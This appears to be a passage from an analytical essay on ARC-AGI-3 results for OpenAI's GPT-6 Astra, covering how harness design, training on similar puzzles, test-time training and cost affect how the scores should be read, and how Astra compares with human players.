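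OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

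ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

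| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

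TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking in notes, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons briefly in private loses that reasoning every turn. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

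Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to Astra's top score because it relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers cannot use. This is a good reason not to rank models by that score. TNW acknowledges that it and many other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

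It is a weaker reason to dismiss the 99.9% as a measure of what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra remember its own thinking, but does not tell it the rules of any game or give it a program for solving them. In-context adaptation requires some kind of memory. AdA also adapted better in XLand with a longer memory, which would not normally count as cheating. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on other grounds, arguing that it allows a fair comparison and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

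Other harnesses give much more help. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools.

Harnesses can also contain the developer's knowledge of particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one. The harness's designers had built it around a small set of public games. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Chollet's demand for developer-aware generalisation rules out this kind of help, because the designers had already done much of the generalising.

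Even elaborate harnesses do not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 63.1% on the public games at a cost of $4,788, another that scored 38.1% for $18,000, and a third, with memory and tools for running code, that scored 5.2% for $2,912.

### Training on similar puzzles

ARC Prize can keep its test puzzles secret, but anyone can study the published ones, generate many similar puzzles and train a model on them. The secret puzzles would then be new to the model but of a familiar kind, as in the XLand tests.

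Jolicoeur-Martineau's "Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks" won first prize for a paper in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. It describes a network with only about 7 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles, that repeatedly revises a draft answer. According to ARC Prize, the network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It cannot read a sentence or play a game, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is compatible with having no general ability. The much lower score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests, however, that the newer puzzles are harder to prepare for.

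The leading competitors combined this preparation with test-time training, a form of fine-tuning in which the network trains on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve:

1. The system hides one of the puzzle's example pairs and treats it as a practice test, with the remaining pairs as the examples.
2. It makes variants of this practice puzzle by rotating or reflecting all the grids, or by swapping colours.
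3. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on the variants.
4. The copy answers the real test, and the system discards it before the next puzzle.

The majority puzzle above has two pairs. The system could hide either one and put each version in eight orientations, which gives 16 practice puzzles without changing any colours. MindsAI, which led the 2024 competition with 55.5%, used test-time training. So did NVARC, which won in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and also trained on many artificial puzzles.

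Test-time training is real adaptation, but its success depends on earlier preparation. The network has usually trained on many other ARC puzzles, and developers choose the variants knowing that ARC rules mostly still hold when a puzzle is rotated or its colours are changed. Both would lower the system's score under Chollet's formula.

An entry called CompressARC does without that earlier practice, starting with random weights for each puzzle and training only on that puzzle. ARC Prize reports that it scores roughly 20% or more on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The network still has a design suited to grids, but it cannot be recalling similar puzzles, because it has not been trained on any.

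For the large commercial models, the evidence of preparation is less direct. ARC Prize's test harness presents the colours in the grid puzzles as numbers and never mentions ARC or colours. Yet when ARC Prize tested a version of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the numbers by their correct ARC colours, such as green for 3. Its training data evidently included plenty of ARC material. That material may not have included the test puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell whether Google had used it on purpose. But the puzzles were less new to the model than they would be to a person trying one for the first time.

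Developers have had ARC-AGI-3's preview games since July 2025 and 25 public games since March 2026. That was enough time to build similar games and train a model on them by reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's account of Astra does not describe Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did this. If it did, part of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% would reflect practice on similar games.

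An experiment on the public games suggests how much direct experience helps. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 games and wrote manuals for them. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the same games with no prior knowledge and 96.42 after reading the manuals. Bedi was promoting his own software, but the result is unsurprising. The second score measures how well Gemini can follow another agent's notes, and is almost no evidence that it could have learned the games itself.

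High scores on the public games also predict little about scores on the hidden ones. ARC Prize reports, in an account of prizewinning entries to the 2026 competition, that one entrant found local tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Astra's results avoid this problem because they come from unpublished games.

Astra's notes are some of the best evidence that it was working out the rules as it played. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, coordinates and the effects of its controls in a compact notation of its own. One note gave the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, and another listed the order in which to extend and shorten them. These facts were specific to the game it was playing, so a model that had only stored solutions to other games would not have had them. But the notes do not show where Astra learned to look for such facts. It could have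 learned a general method for investigating any unfamiliar system, or one that works only for small, deterministic games on a grid.

The two possibilities resemble what Raventós and colleagues' study found. Its transformers had learned ridge regression, which is much more general than a list of training problems but applies only to linear problems. Testing Astra in another format would help to show which possibility is correct, as the move from grids to games did for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 has a tightly bounded scope, with fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

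### Actions, dollars and human players

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With maximum reasoning and the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, even on games that an AI could solve.

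Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that each person solved them all. A human entry on its leaderboard scored 95.3% on the public games, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

The comparison favours Astra in other ways. The testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $5 for each game they completed. This gave them a reason to finish quickly but not to save actions, and trying something is often faster than thinking about it. Astra could reason at length before every move. OpenAI notes that models do not know how ARC Prize will score them either, so Astra was not deliberately saving actions, but it normally thinks before acting.

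Action counts also leave out what a player knew before the game began, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all relevant priors and experience. A large language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, quite possibly including thousands of descriptions of games. People have years of experience with physical objects, and many have played video games too. Nobody knows how to measure these kinds of experience on one scale. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it needs little experience of a new game, but much weaker evidence that it learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's sense.

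ARC Prize paid its testers $115 a session plus the bonuses, or at most about $18 a game. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the full benchmark at more than 150 games. Spread over 150 games, the run would have cost $174 a game, nearly ten times what a person earned, and the 99.9% run would have cost $125 a game. The real gap is probably larger in both cases, because the Semi-Private set is only part of the full benchmark.

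Most of the testers' pay was for their time and willingness to take part. ARC Prize also calculated what the energy a player's brain uses would cost at electricity prices, which was about 0.067 cents a game. Neither that figure nor Astra's bill is the full cost of the intelligence involved, because the first leaves out everything else a person needs and the second leaves out most of what went into developing Astra.

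High spending is a stronger reason to discount individual scores than to discount the general trend. In December 2025, a system from the company Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for about $30 a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 and NVARC 24% for $0.20. Poetiq led partly by paying for more attempts and checks on each puzzle. But the price of a given score has fallen fast. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, compares two models that scored about 75% on ARC-AGI-1. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cost $200 a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49, about 400 times less.
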